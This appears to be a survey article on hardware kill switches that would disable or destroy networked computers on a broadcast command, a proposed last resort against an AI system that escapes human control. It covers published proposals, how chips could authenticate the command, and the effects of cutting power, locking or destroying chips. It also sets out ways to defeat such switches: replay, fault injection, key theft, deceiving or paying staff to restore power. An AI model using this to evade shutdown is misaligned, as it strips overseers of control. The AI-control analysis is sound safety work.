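# Hardware Kill Switches That Disable or Destroy Networked Computers on a Broadcast Signal

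## What a broadcast kill switch is and who has proposed one

A broadcast kill switch is a mechanism installed in many computers so that one message sent to all of them at once, the kill command, can disable or destroy them. Its advocates want a last resort against an AI system that has escaped human control and copied itself onto machines its developers do not own. Each machine would need a receiver, a way to verify that the command is genuine, and a circuit that disables or destroys the machine once the command is verified. No government or company appears to have built such a system for computers in general.

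People also use "kill switch" for several other things, including a power switch that somebody with access has to throw to cut the electricity to one machine or building. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut it down.

Axios describes two arrangements for stopping AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) through software. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has developed a product called "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. At OpenAI, a monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Both arrangements depend on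 software that still responds to its operator's commands.

A legal order to shut down depends on its recipients to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would rely on the cooperation of private companies, as the broadcaster DW notes. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* similarly uses the term mainly for procedures to halt development and deployment quickly, rather than for a physical switch.

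All of these work while the operator still controls the machines. Advocates of a broadcast kill switch want it in the hardware because it is meant for cases where the operator has lost that control.

### The case for hardware

The most careful statement of the general argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. Chips are physical objects, and the report lists four properties that make them easier to govern:

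- Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- Access is excludable, because a supplier can keep a chip out of someone's hands.
- Computing power is quantifiable, so authorities can measure and verify it.
- The supply chain is concentrated in a small number of firms.

The concentration of chip production matters most for a kill switch, because if a handful of firms make the relevant chips, a rule that binds those firms puts the circuit into every new chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that as of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nanometres, and three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated the production of advanced logic chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the same case but cites Sastry and colleagues for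 it, so it adds little independent evidence.

A limit built into a chip also stays with it, whoever owns it and wherever it goes. Sastry and colleagues add that the features that make advanced chips hard to manufacture also make them hard to modify.

In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) argue for hardware protection on different grounds. They are concerned with artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical system that surpasses people in many skills at once. They assume that an ASI could rewrite any software, including the safety features in its own code. Earlier work had argued that nobody could control or contain a superintelligence. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy reply that those arguments rest on the assumption that the protection is inside the AI system's code, so they don't apply to protection in the surrounding machines. If they are right,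 the earlier results don't rule out a switch outside the AI system, but they don't show that one would work either.

They also hope for deterrence, because a system that knew people could end it might behave better. But they concede that no software has yet come to understand deterrence on its own, and that deterrence alone would not be enough.

The argument from supply-chain concentration fits AI accelerators, the chips designed for AI arithmetic, much better than it fits computers in general. Phones, routers and industrial controllers use many kinds of chip from many suppliers, and the billions of devices already in use have no kill circuit. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from such controls. Advocates therefore have to choose between a switch in a few kinds of chip, which regulation could conceivably require but which would miss most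 computers, and a switch in every computer, which the concentration argument does little to support. The Island Problem's *Centralized Off-Switch*, an informal web proposal, takes the narrower option and would put a control in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which much AI work runs. The control is intended to stop an AI system that spreads like a virus through software flaws to millions of devices, and the proposal relies on GPUs because hardware remains so difficult to produce.

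### How the designs differ

Designs vary in what triggers the switch, what it does to the machine, and what enforces it.

A kill switch can trigger when a signal arrives or when an expected signal stops arriving. Engineers call the second kind a dead-man switch. With the first kind, a lost or blocked kill command leaves the machine running, whereas with a dead-man switch, a broken transmitter shuts down healthy machines.

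**Effect.** A reset returns the machine to a known state, from which it carries on working. Disabling stops the machine in a way that somebody can later reverse. Destruction damages it so that the owner has to replace it. A chip that has permanently lost one essential connection counts as destroyed, even if it looks undamaged.

**Enforcement.** A switch in ordinary software is the most flexible and the easiest to tamper with. Firmware, the low-level software stored inside a device, is harder to reach, but its maker can usually update it, so in principle an intruder might too. A hardwired circuit is fixed at manufacture and no software can change it, which stops intruders from altering it but also stops its designers from correcting a mistake. Ansari notes a related weakness of security hardware, which is that it needs replacing if its built-in cryptographic method becomes obsolete.

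Four technical terms recur in these designs. A *hash function* turns any input into a short string of fixed length that is easy to compute but practically impossible to work back from, so a chip can store the hash of a secret number without revealing the number. A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message; anyone with the matching public key can verify it but cannot produce a new one. A *nonce* is a number used only once. A device that sends a nonce and requires an answer based on it will not accept a recording of an old answer. A *one-time programmable fuse* is a tiny element on a chip that an electric current can change once, permanently. Manufacturers use these fuses to store keys, but they can also serve as irreversible switches.

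### The proposals

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose the design closest to a true broadcast kill switch. Their "Kill ASI Switch" would be triggered by a radio signal broadcast worldwide, by a signal over the internet, or when a local dead-man component stopped receiving a regular "All-OK" message. The device would then enter a safe mode, in which it could remove the AI system's code and act as a decoy that listens for surviving copies nearby. Its user would supposedly notice no difference. The switch could also target only particular AI systems.

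They chose a reset because they think an AI system can survive a power cut by restarting from files on the drive once the power returns. The reset therefore targets memory, including stored code and data. They call destroying devices a last resort because people need them.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want the switch to be mandatory in all new devices in every country. They also want laws that would allow the destruction of any device without it in an existential emergency. They admit that older devices and storage media are a problem because nobody can prepare them. Most of the world's computers would be older devices in the early years of such a scheme, so the proposal could still mean destroying hardware on a very large scale.

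The switch could form part of the proposed "watchdogs", separate hardware components on the data bus (the connection between the main processor and parts such as the drive). A watchdog runs its own software, which the main processor can neither read nor alter, and an outside server checks that software by comparing hashes. This is closer to isolated firmware than to a hardwired circuit. The design therefore relies on the watchdog's isolation, despite the proposal's own warning that nothing programmable would be off-limits in a conflict with a superintelligence.

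Wittkotter and Yampolskiy wrote a separate paper on the switch itself. *An open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy*, an informal critique, quotes that paper's central assumption, that people could send "encrypted, authenticatable signals to all devices via the Internet or Radio". The critic doubts this, and also argues that a civilisation competent enough to agree on such infrastructure would not have let a dangerous AI system loose. That argument goes too far, since societies do prepare for accidents they also try to prevent. But it is a valid objection to the demand that every country adopt the switch, because Wittkotter and Yampolskiy don't explain how to achieve that.

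Sastry and colleagues discuss a more modest mechanism called hardware-based remote enforcement. A co-processor on the AI chip would hold a signed digital certificate that acts as a licence. A regulator would renew the licence periodically, and a chip with an expired or illegitimate licence would stop or slow down. The regulator could therefore act by withholding renewal, without sending a kill command. This is a permission-based off-switch, although HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* presented it to the public as a kill switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) has since developed a circuit design for this type of off-switch.

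The 2024 report calls this whole class of enforcement "highly speculative" and says its feasibility is unproven. It suggests that remote disabling may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. It also warns that attackers, or a misaligned AI system, might use the disabling mechanism against the computers people depend on.

Deshapriya (2023), in the forum post *Safeguarding Humanity*, proposes that the main processor of every AI system should draw its power through a one-time programmable chip. Nobody could reprogram the chip after its initial setting, so software running on the processor could not alter it to keep the power on. The machine's manufacturer or owner would control the chip, and a common rule would extend the requirement to all robots and robotic military equipment. The post barely covers broadcasting. A commenter asks how the chip would receive the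 kill signal, and suggests either a reserved band of radio spectrum with an antenna attached directly to the chip, or a shutdown whenever a regular signal stops. The commenter also asks who would hold the codes, since leaks become more likely as more people hold them, but a single run of accidents could leave nobody able to act if only a few do.

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagined a different kind of network, in which non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters in many places would physically shut down any infrastructure that seemed to be running rogue AI agents. Because the emitters would be outside the computers, the computers would need no special circuit, and old machines would be as vulnerable as new ones. For the same reason, this is not strictly a broadcast kill switch. The network would need a way to identify which sites were running rogue AI, and a monitoring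 system that reads arbitrary network traffic gives an intruder far more to attack than a circuit that accepts a single message. A pulse would also hit anything else in range.

| Proposal | Trigger | Effect on the machine | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittkotter and Yampolskiy | Radio or internet signal, or a missing all-clear | Reset | Isolated hardware with its own software |
| Sastry and colleagues | Licence not renewed | Disabling or slower running | Co-processor on the chip, with firmware updates |
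| Deshapriya | Command from owner or manufacturer, route unspecified | Disabling by loss of power | One-time programmable chip |
| Critch | Signs of rogue AI at a site | Shutdown, probably with damage | Emitters outside the machine |

Two further forum proposals show how loosely people use the term. *Exploring last resort measures for AI alignment* suggests a dead-man switch that would unplug all AI servers, along with any servers that could train a replacement, once a signal stopped. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes running the AI system under a form of encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it, which requires no hardware switch. The key would be split among custodians, and a set number of them would have to take part before anyone could exchange readable text with the system. If the system misbehaved, the custodians would destroy enough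 of their shares to cut it off.

Much of this literature is informal. The preprint of *Principles for New ASI Safety Paradigms*, posted in November 2021, is marked as not peer-reviewed, and several of the other proposals are forum posts or web pages of a few hundred words. The engineering literature mostly covers other mechanisms. Ansari surveyed hardware proposals for governing AI and sorted them into 20 mechanisms, none of which is a switch triggered by a command broadcast to every machine. The off-switches in the survey act when a licence runs out. Ansari rates them as needing research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari also rates remote disabling as politically speculative, because many states would refuse to let others hold such power over their chips.

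No published design also seems to combine a hash check, a hardwired circuit and destruction of the machine, although the literature is scattered and one may exist. These elements appear separately in existing work. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, already contains keys that the manufacturer fused into it. Ansari describes a design for tamper-proof AI chips that would permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses, but it would do so in response to physical intrusion rather than an outside command.

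## How a chip could recognise a genuine kill command

A chip with a kill switch has to accept the genuine command and refuse every imitation for as long as the machine stays in service. Its designers should assume that an attacker can buy the same model of chip, open it, read everything stored in it, and record every broadcast it receives. In the basic case the chip cannot reply, because a broadcast travels only one way.

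In the blog post *Controlling a Minefield*, the programmer Wellons (2008) worked through the same problem for a fictional weapon, a minefield in the television series *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*. The mines are identical and replicate to fill any gap. Wellons wanted a signal that only the minefield's owners could use to shut it down. Because the enemy could capture and study a mine, he concluded that the mines must hold no secrets. The post is informal, but its designs all have counterparts in published cryptography.

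### Passwords and hash locks

The simplest switch stores the same password in every chip and compares each incoming message with it. Anyone who extracts the password from one chip, possibly without opening it, can then kill all the others. Many RFID tags, the small radio labels on goods and packaging, have a kill command that permanently silences the tag when a reader sends the right password. *Remote Power Analysis of RFID Tags* (2007), a thesis supervised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes how to extract these passwords by monitoring the tags' power consumption. The attack worked on tags from several major vendors. Oren and Shamir's *Remote password extraction from RFID tags*, the peer-reviewed version, adds that the attacker needs no physical contact with the tag.

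Giving each chip its own password would confine the damage to the captured chip. But the key holder would have to store and broadcast a password for every machine. A billion 16-byte passwords would take up 16 gigabytes.

A secret key shared by all the chips is no safer, even if nobody ever transmits it. Two parties who share a key can protect their messages with a message authentication code, a short value that the sender computes from the message and the key and the receiver recomputes. This fails in a broadcast because every receiver holds the key, so any of them could forge messages to the rest (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005, *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*). A broadcaster needs an asymmetric method, which lets receivers verify messages but not produce them.

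A hash lock is the cheapest way to get that asymmetry. Before manufacture, the key holder picks a long random number, the kill code, and computes its hash, which the manufacturer builds into every chip. When a number of the right length arrives, the circuit hashes it and triggers the switch if the result exactly matches the stored hash. An attacker who reads the hash out of a captured chip can still only guess at the code. The circuit can also be small and completely fixed. It ignores everything except numbers of the set length, so an intruder has no software to take over.

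*Security and Privacy Aspects of Low-Cost Radio Frequency Identification Systems* (Weis, Sarma and colleagues, 2004) describes hash locks for RFID tags, where the secret unlocks a tag instead of killing it. In one version of Wellons's minefield, the mines store the hash of a passphrase. In the other, they store the product of two very large prime numbers, and the owners shut the field down by broadcasting the primes. A mine can easily check the primes by multiplying them, but recovering them from the stored product is impractical.

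He named MD5 and SHA-1 as possible hash functions. Researchers can now construct pairs of inputs that share an MD5 or SHA-1 hash, which makes both functions unsafe for many purposes. This technique wouldn't open a hash lock, because the attacker has to find an input that matches a hash somebody else chose. A designer today would still use a stronger function such as SHA-256, since nobody can change the function once the chips are made.

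With a hash lock, broadcasting the kill code makes it public, so anyone who records it can send it again. Security engineers call this a replay attack. The recording would still work on machines that had been repaired since the first broadcast, machines that were switched off during it, and new machines built with the same hash. If the switch only disables machines, an attacker could disable them again each time their owners got them running.

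The key holder cannot restrict the code to one data centre, because sending it there reveals it to everyone who can listen, and it works on every chip in the world that stores the same hash. Engineers cannot rehearse with the real code for the same reason. They could test the circuit on sample chips with a different hash, but the first full trial of the system would be its use in an emergency.

### Numbered codes and hash chains

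One fix is to store several hashes, each for a different code, and have the chip stop accepting each code after it is used. Wellons suggests using separate secrets anyway, so that different codes can carry different orders. A list of 1,000 SHA-256 hashes takes 32 kilobytes, which is a lot for a small fixed circuit.

A hash chain does the same job with one stored value. Suppose the key holder wants 100 codes. They start with a random number and hash it 100 times, each time hashing the previous result. The manufacturer puts only the final result into the chips. The key holder uses the earlier numbers as codes, in reverse order. The first kill code is the number just before the stored value, so the chip hashes it once and finds a match. After acting, the chip replaces its stored value with the code it has just received. The next code must hash to that one, so a recording of the old code no longer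 works.

A chip that misses some codes can catch up, because hashing a later code enough times produces the value the chip holds. But an attacker could send random numbers to make the chip hash each one many times before rejecting it. Perrig and colleagues, who use hash chains in their own broadcast scheme, recommend limiting how many steps a receiver will try, starting at about 16 and dropping to 1 after a failure. With a tight limit on a kill switch, a machine that spent years in storage might have missed too many codes to recognise a genuine one.

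Hash chains limit replay but don't prevent it entirely. A machine that was off during the first broadcast still holds the old value, so a recording of the first code will work on it years later. The key holder also has to use the codes in order, because anyone who learns the fifth code can compute the first four by hashing. The chip needs rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power, so the design is no longer completely hardwired. An intruder who can restore the old value in that memory can make the old codes work again.

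### Why challenge-response does not fit a broadcast

Challenge-response prevents replay because the chip sends the key holder a new nonce each time and accepts only an answer computed from it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses this method for licences that keep individual chips running.

Challenge-response authentication cannot work over a one-way broadcast, because each chip must send its nonce to the key holder. Each nonce is different and needs its own answer, so the key holder must reply to each chip separately instead of sending one command to all of them.

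The main difficulty is that the exchange depends on the machine the key holder wants to stop. If an AI system controls that machine's network connection, it can keep the nonce from getting out, and then nobody can produce a valid kill command for the machine. The number of answers is a smaller problem. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so a billion of them would fill 64 gigabytes, and a large data centre could compute them.

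### Signed commands, counters and clocks

A signed message is the closest a broadcast can come to challenge-response. The key holder writes a message specifying the order, the machines it applies to, and a date or serial number, then signs the whole message with a private key. Every chip holds the matching public key and uses it to check the signature before acting.

Wellons settles on this design and points out that criminals already run something like it. A botnet is a network of infected computers under one person's control. If the infecting program accepts only signed commands, researchers can take it apart and learn everything in it but still cannot issue orders to the network. So authenticated broadcasting to many untrusted machines works in practice, though botnets do it in software and their machines can usually reply.

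Signatures make the switch far more flexible than a hash lock. One key can authorise many different orders, such as disabling a single model of chip. Engineers can also rehearse safely, because a command addressed to one test chip won't work on any others if somebody records and replays it. Targeting chips by region is harder than targeting them by model, because the manufacturer can fix the model number in the circuit, but a chip can't reliably determine which country it is in after its owner resells it.

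Timestamps would make replay useless, as Wellons says, but only if each machine can compare them with a reliable clock or record of earlier commands.

**Counters.** The chip stores the serial number of the last command it accepted and rejects any command whose number isn't higher. To stop an intruder from turning the number back, the designer can record it in antifuses, which can be programmed only once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calculates that 2,000 antifuse bits would be enough to count daily licences for five years. A kill switch would need far fewer. However, writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the circuit, and the same paper notes that somebody might disable that supply. Doing so would block genuine commands if the chip acts only after updating the counter, or let old commands work again if it acts regardless.

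A counter also does not protect a machine that never received the original command. Suppose the key holder sends command 7 in an emergency while a spare computer sits in a warehouse with its counter at 6. Two years later, a recording of command 7 will still disable that computer. The key holder could broadcast a harmless command 8 after the emergency to advance every counter, but the spare computer would have to receive that too.

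An expiry date solves the warehouse problem if the chip has a trustworthy clock. Software or network messages can set the clock in an ordinary computer, so the switch would need its own clock with a battery. An intruder could turn the clock back to make an expired command valid again, or forward to make a genuine command look expired. With regular signed time signals, the chip could refuse to let its clock fall behind the latest signal, but this would protect only the machines that receive the signals.

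### Authentication by delayed disclosure

Signatures used to be too expensive for many devices. When Perrig and colleagues wrote in 2005, they put the cost of methods with a shared key at between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the cost of signature methods. Their scheme, TESLA, authenticates broadcasts mostly with the cheaper kind. It combines a hash chain with a clock, and works like this:

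1. The sender divides time into intervals, say of one second, and assigns each interval a key from a hash chain. Receivers start with an authenticated copy of the first key in the chain.
2. To send a message in interval 100, the sender attaches an authentication code computed from key 100, which nobody else has yet.
3. The receiver cannot verify the code at this point. It uses its clock to check that the sender cannot yet have disclosed key 100, and stores the message.
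4. In interval 103, the sender broadcasts key 100. The receiver hashes it back to a key it already trusts, and then uses it to verify the stored message.

By interval 103 anyone can compute a valid code with key 100, but receivers now reject any new message that uses it. The asymmetry comes from the sender having each key a few seconds before everyone else. Receivers don't have to catch every disclosure, since they can compute a missing key from any later one. A kill switch could therefore stay silent for years. With one key a minute, ten years would take a chain of about 5.3 million keys, and a chip could hash back through it in a reasonable time.

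The clock is the weak part. Perrig and colleagues call checking the timing "by far the most delicate point" in building the system securely. The receiver needs a reliable upper limit on how far its clock lags behind the sender's, and their simple method for setting one requires the receiver to send a message and get a reply. A factory could do this once for a receive-only chip, but the clock would then drift. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about ten minutes a year, or nearly two hours in ten years. To allow for that error, the key holder would have to wait for hours between sending a kill command and disclosing the key that makes it work, which is a serious delay in an emergency.

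A TESLA receiver also drops any message that arrives so late that its key might already be public, even if the message is genuine. This helps prevent false firing, but it also lets anyone who can slow the network down stop the command.

For AI accelerators, an ordinary signature is a better choice than TESLA's delayed disclosure because the circuit needed to check it would occupy very little of the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that a compact signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, and that the whole security block needs about 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. TESLA was designed for streams of many packets that each need authentication, while a kill switch might receive only one message in its life. Delayed disclosure might still suit very cheap devices, but those are also the least likely to contain a protected clock.

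### The key that nobody can replace

If software can change the public key in the chip, an intruder can substitute their own and take over the switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore proposes hardwiring the key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical pattern. This also reduces the risk that somebody writes the wrong key into a finished chip, by accident or on purpose.

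The drawback is that nobody can replace the key. If someone steals the private key, they can command every chip that contains the matching public key until the last one leaves service. With a kill switch, the thief could shut down chips that ought to be running. The same theft would do less immediate harm in a licensing system, because it would let the thief keep chips running after they ought to have stopped.

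A designer could hardwire a second public key as a backup. Its holder could cancel the first key by broadcasting a command that makes each chip blow a fuse. But some machines will miss the broadcast, and it may also come too late. People usually discover that a key has leaked when somebody uses it, and by then a switch that destroys hardware will already have destroyed machines.

Petrie's paper also suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one stolen key exposes only one batch. This would suit a kill switch well. A command to all machines would need a signature for each batch, but a thousand 64-byte signatures take up only 64 kilobytes. Protecting a thousand private keys would be harder, and the benefit disappears if the key holder stores them all in the same place.

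### What quantum computers would change

A hardwired key and the mathematics behind it have to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. The common signature methods, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, rely on problems that a large quantum computer could solve efficiently with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Someone with such a machine could compute the private key from the public key, which is in every chip and which anyone can read. Wellons's lock made of two primes would also fail, because Shor's algorithm factors large numbers. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantum computer big enough to break the key sizes in use, but a chip sold today might still be running when somebody does.

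Hashes hold up much better against quantum computers. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for finding a hash's input, reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root, so a 128-bit code would take about 2⁶⁴ steps and a 256-bit code about 2¹²⁸. The steps must run one after another, and dividing the search among many machines speeds it up only modestly. At a billion steps a second, an optimistic speed for a quantum computer, a single machine would need nearly 500 years to break a 128-bit code. A million machines working together could do it in about six months, but a 256-bit code would remain out of reach.

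Signatures can be built from hashes alone. The oldest method, which Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s, amounts to a large set of hash locks. The key holder prepares two random numbers for each of the 256 bits in a message's hash, one to reveal if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The hashes of all 512 numbers form the public key. To sign, the key holder reveals one number from each pair, and the chip hashes these numbers and checks the results against the public key. Each key can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers and allow forgeries. This is a small drawback for a command that the key holder hopes never to send. If several commands are needed, a tree of hashes can tie many such keys to a single stored value. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST approved a hash-based signature standard, SLH-DSA, which lets the key holder sign many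 messages with one key without keeping count.

Hash-based signatures are long, though. A basic Lamport signature, with the hashes the chip needs to reconstruct the public key, is about 16 kilobytes. Sending it over a slow radio link at 100 bits a second would take 22 minutes, compared with under three seconds for a 256-bit kill code.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends giving each chip several circuits that use different algorithms, some of them resistant to quantum attack. If any one circuit can trigger a kill switch, an attacker needs to break only the weakest algorithm. Requiring every circuit to accept the command makes forgery harder, but then a fault in one circuit stops the switch from working.

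### Could somebody guess the code?

The Bitcoin network's hash rate is a realistic upper estimate of how fast anyone could guess, because its machines do almost nothing except compute SHA-256 hashes. According to *Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash* (2026), the world computes about 10²¹ hashes a second, nearly all of them for Bitcoin. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) reported in October that the network's seven-day average had risen back above that rate.

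One can also calculate the figure from the network's difficulty setting, which determines the average number of hashes needed to produce a block of transactions. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion for 27 November 2026. Multiplying this by 4,295,032,833, the factor in *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, gives about 6.2 × 10²³ hashes per block. At the intended rate of one block every 600 seconds, that is 1.04 × 10²¹ hashes a second.

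An attacker who had read the hash out of a chip and could test 10²¹ codes a second would make about 3 × 10²⁹ guesses in ten years (about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds).

| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all | Chance of success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 4 minutes | Certain |
| 80-bit random code | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 20 minutes | Certain |
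| 128-bit random code | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 billion years | About 10⁻⁹ |
| 256-bit random code | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁴⁸ years | About 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The assumption favours the attacker, since Bitcoin machines perform one specialised calculation and their owners couldn't simply use them to guess a kill switch's code. Even if the guessing rate doubled every year for the ten years, the chance of finding a 128-bit code would rise to only about one in ten million.

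A one-in-a-billion chance may still seem too high when a single success would unlock every device that shares the hash. Using 256 bits would make the chance negligible and add only 16 bytes to the chip and to the message. Giving every device its own code would limit the damage from a lucky guess, but it would also give the attacker more targets. An attacker who had the hashes of a billion different 128-bit codes and made 3 × 10²⁹ guesses would probably find at least one code, though that code would kill only one machine.

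All these figures assume a random code. Wellons's suggestion of a strong passphrase is therefore risky, as the six-word example shows, and a phrase a person made up would probably be guessed sooner. A faulty random number generator would also make the code easier to guess, without anyone noticing, because a predictable 256-bit number looks much like an unpredictable one.

### Easier ways in

Someone who wanted to set off a well-designed switch would try to steal its 256-bit code or find a mistake in the circuit, because either would be easier than guessing the code.

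Wellons's lock with two primes contains such a mistake. As he describes it, each mine multiplies any pair of numbers it receives and shuts down if the product equals its stored number. An enemy who captures a mine could read the stored number and broadcast it along with the number 1. The product would match, and the whole field would shut down without the enemy having to factor the stored number. Making the mines reject 1 would easily fix this, but someone has to spot the problem before the mines are manufactured.

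The connection between the check and the switch may also be a weak point. Perrig and colleagues warn that when one component verifies a message and another acts on it, the path between them must be trustworthy, or unverified messages can get in. In a kill switch, the path might be a single wire that carries the signal "code accepted". A fault that triggers this signal has the same effect as the right code, however long the code is.

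Attackers can cause such faults deliberately. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* discusses glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the voltage or uses a laser to make a circuit skip a check. As a defence, it proposes thousands of separate security blocks, most of which an attacker would have to defeat. Glitching that needs physical access is a minor threat for false firing, since anyone that close to a computer could break it by other means. Accidental faults matter more because there are so many machines. If each circuit wrongly signalled a match once in a million years of operation, a billion machines would have about 1,000 false firings a year. Requiring several independent circuits to agree would reduce that figure, but more machines would fail to respond to a real command. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture could be worse than either, because it might work remotely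 on every chip. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

The secret that authorises the kill command has to exist before the first chip leaves the factory and remain confidential and usable until the last one is scrapped, which could be decades later. The key holder can test a stored kill code without sending it, by hashing it on an isolated computer and comparing the result with the public hash. But every test takes the code out of storage and exposes it to people and equipment that might leak it. Extra copies guard against loss but increase the risk of theft. Splitting the secret among several holders eases this problem, but no choice of hash or signature removes it.

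## Switching off, erasing and physically destroying a computer

Once a chip accepts a kill command, the circuit can do anything from cutting the power for a second to ruining the chip. How well each effect would work against an escaped AI system depends partly on how hard it is to get the machine running again and partly on what happens to the system's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Weights are ordinary files, and even physically destroying a machine leaves any copies on unaffected machines intact.

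The table lists the effects roughly from most to least reversible. The recovery times are estimates that assume staff can reach the machines, and they would be longer if millions of machines failed at once.

| Effect | What stops | What survives | Recovery | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | All computing | Every file on the drives | Minutes to hours | Loss of any service on the same machines |
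| Blocking chip operations | The chip's calculations | The chip, the drives, other processors | Minutes after the key holder releases the lock | The same, until release |
| Erasing encryption keys | Access to the encrypted data | The hardware, and backups under other keys | Hours to days from a backup | Permanent loss of data without a backup |
| Erasing firmware | The machine's ability to start | The hardware and the drives | Hours to weeks, often by hand | Long outages |
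| Blowing a fuse | One function, or the whole chip | Drives and other parts | Days with spares, months without | Cost of new chips |
| Damaging the chip | The damaged circuits | Drives and other parts | Days with spares, months without | Cost of new chips |
| Wrecking the facility | Everything inside | Copies and backups elsewhere | Months to years | Danger to staff and neighbours |
| Electromagnetic pulse | An unpredictable share of electronics, and probably the power grid | Shielded machines and backups | Possibly years | Loss of power and communications across whole regions |

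### Stopping a machine without damaging it

Cutting the power clears a computer's working memory but leaves the files on its drives. Data centres have batteries and generators that can keep them running for hours or days after the grid supply is cut, so a switch has to act inside the building. The shutdown also lasts only until someone on site restores the power, and the AI system could deceive or pay staff to do that.

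A lock inside the chip is harder to undo. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes security circuits that sit among the computing circuits of an AI accelerator, where every critical data path depends on them. A kill command could lock similar circuits, leaving the chip undamaged but unusable. The computer's other processors would still run, however, and could send the weights elsewhere unless the switch stopped them too.

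Phones already have a lock of this kind. Scientific American reported that iPhone thefts plummeted after Apple introduced a remote kill switch for lost and stolen phones. The owner can disable the phone while the thief has it, so such a lock can work against someone who physically controls the machine. But phone thieves mostly want something to resell, and an opponent who badly needed the computing power would try much harder to break the lock.

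Many drives encrypt everything they store, so erasing one short key quickly makes all the data unreadable. This would not stop a model that is already running, because its weights are in working memory in decrypted form, so the switch would also have to cut the power. Erasing firmware stops a machine from starting, and if the update mechanism is erased too, a technician may have to visit each machine. Both methods leave the hardware intact, but erasing keys can still cause permanent damage, for example if a hospital loses the only key to its records.

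### Chips that destroy themselves

The simplest way to destroy a chip is to blow a fuse it needs to work, which leaves the drives, memory and power supply usable.

Engineers at the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell have built a more thorough self-destruct circuit, which Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues (2024) presented at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction*. A physical unclonable function is a circuit that derives a secret number from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The number serves as both a fingerprint and an encryption key. At the error rate given in the paper's full title, about 3.5 bits in 100,000 are wrong, so a 256-bit key would contain an error roughly once in 110 readings. A kill switch that relied on the fingerprint would need error correction, or working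 chips would sometimes produce the wrong key.

Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* describes two ways the chip can destroy the fingerprint. Both apply an abnormally high voltage to the lines connected to the key. One pushes metal atoms out of place until a connection breaks, and the other wears out the transistors' insulation and causes short circuits. Other researchers had reportedly cloned some fingerprint circuits with an electron microscope. The team wanted to prevent such copying, which is a different problem from stopping a computer that somebody else controls.

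It is also unclear how much of the chip stops working. Hunt-Schroeder told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that the damage makes the chip inoperable, though "you're not going to see a cloud of smoke". In Marvell's *Self Destructing Encryption Keys and Static and Dynamic Entropy in One Chip*, he describes the keys as the part that self-destructs. Both descriptions can be right if the chip needs the key for everything it does. An AI accelerator could probably keep doing arithmetic after losing its key, unless its designer had made the arithmetic depend on it. The test chip is good evidence that a modern chip can permanently destroy its own key, but weaker evidence that an accelerator could stop itself this way.

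The inventors want people to be able to trigger the destruction with a command. They told Seven Days that an owner could enter a code before recycling a device, or the chip could react when somebody tampered with its case. They did not know how or when the technology would reach the market.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on destroying electronics by remote signal. It wanted devices that troops could leave on a battlefield without an enemy reusing or studying them. DARPA's launch announcement, *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013), suggested that the trigger could be a signal from command or a condition such as temperature. According to DARPA's *Vanishing Programmable Resources*, the devices were meant to perform comparably to ordinary commercial electronics. But the demonstration planned for the end of the programme was a simple sensor circuit that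 could communicate with a remote user.

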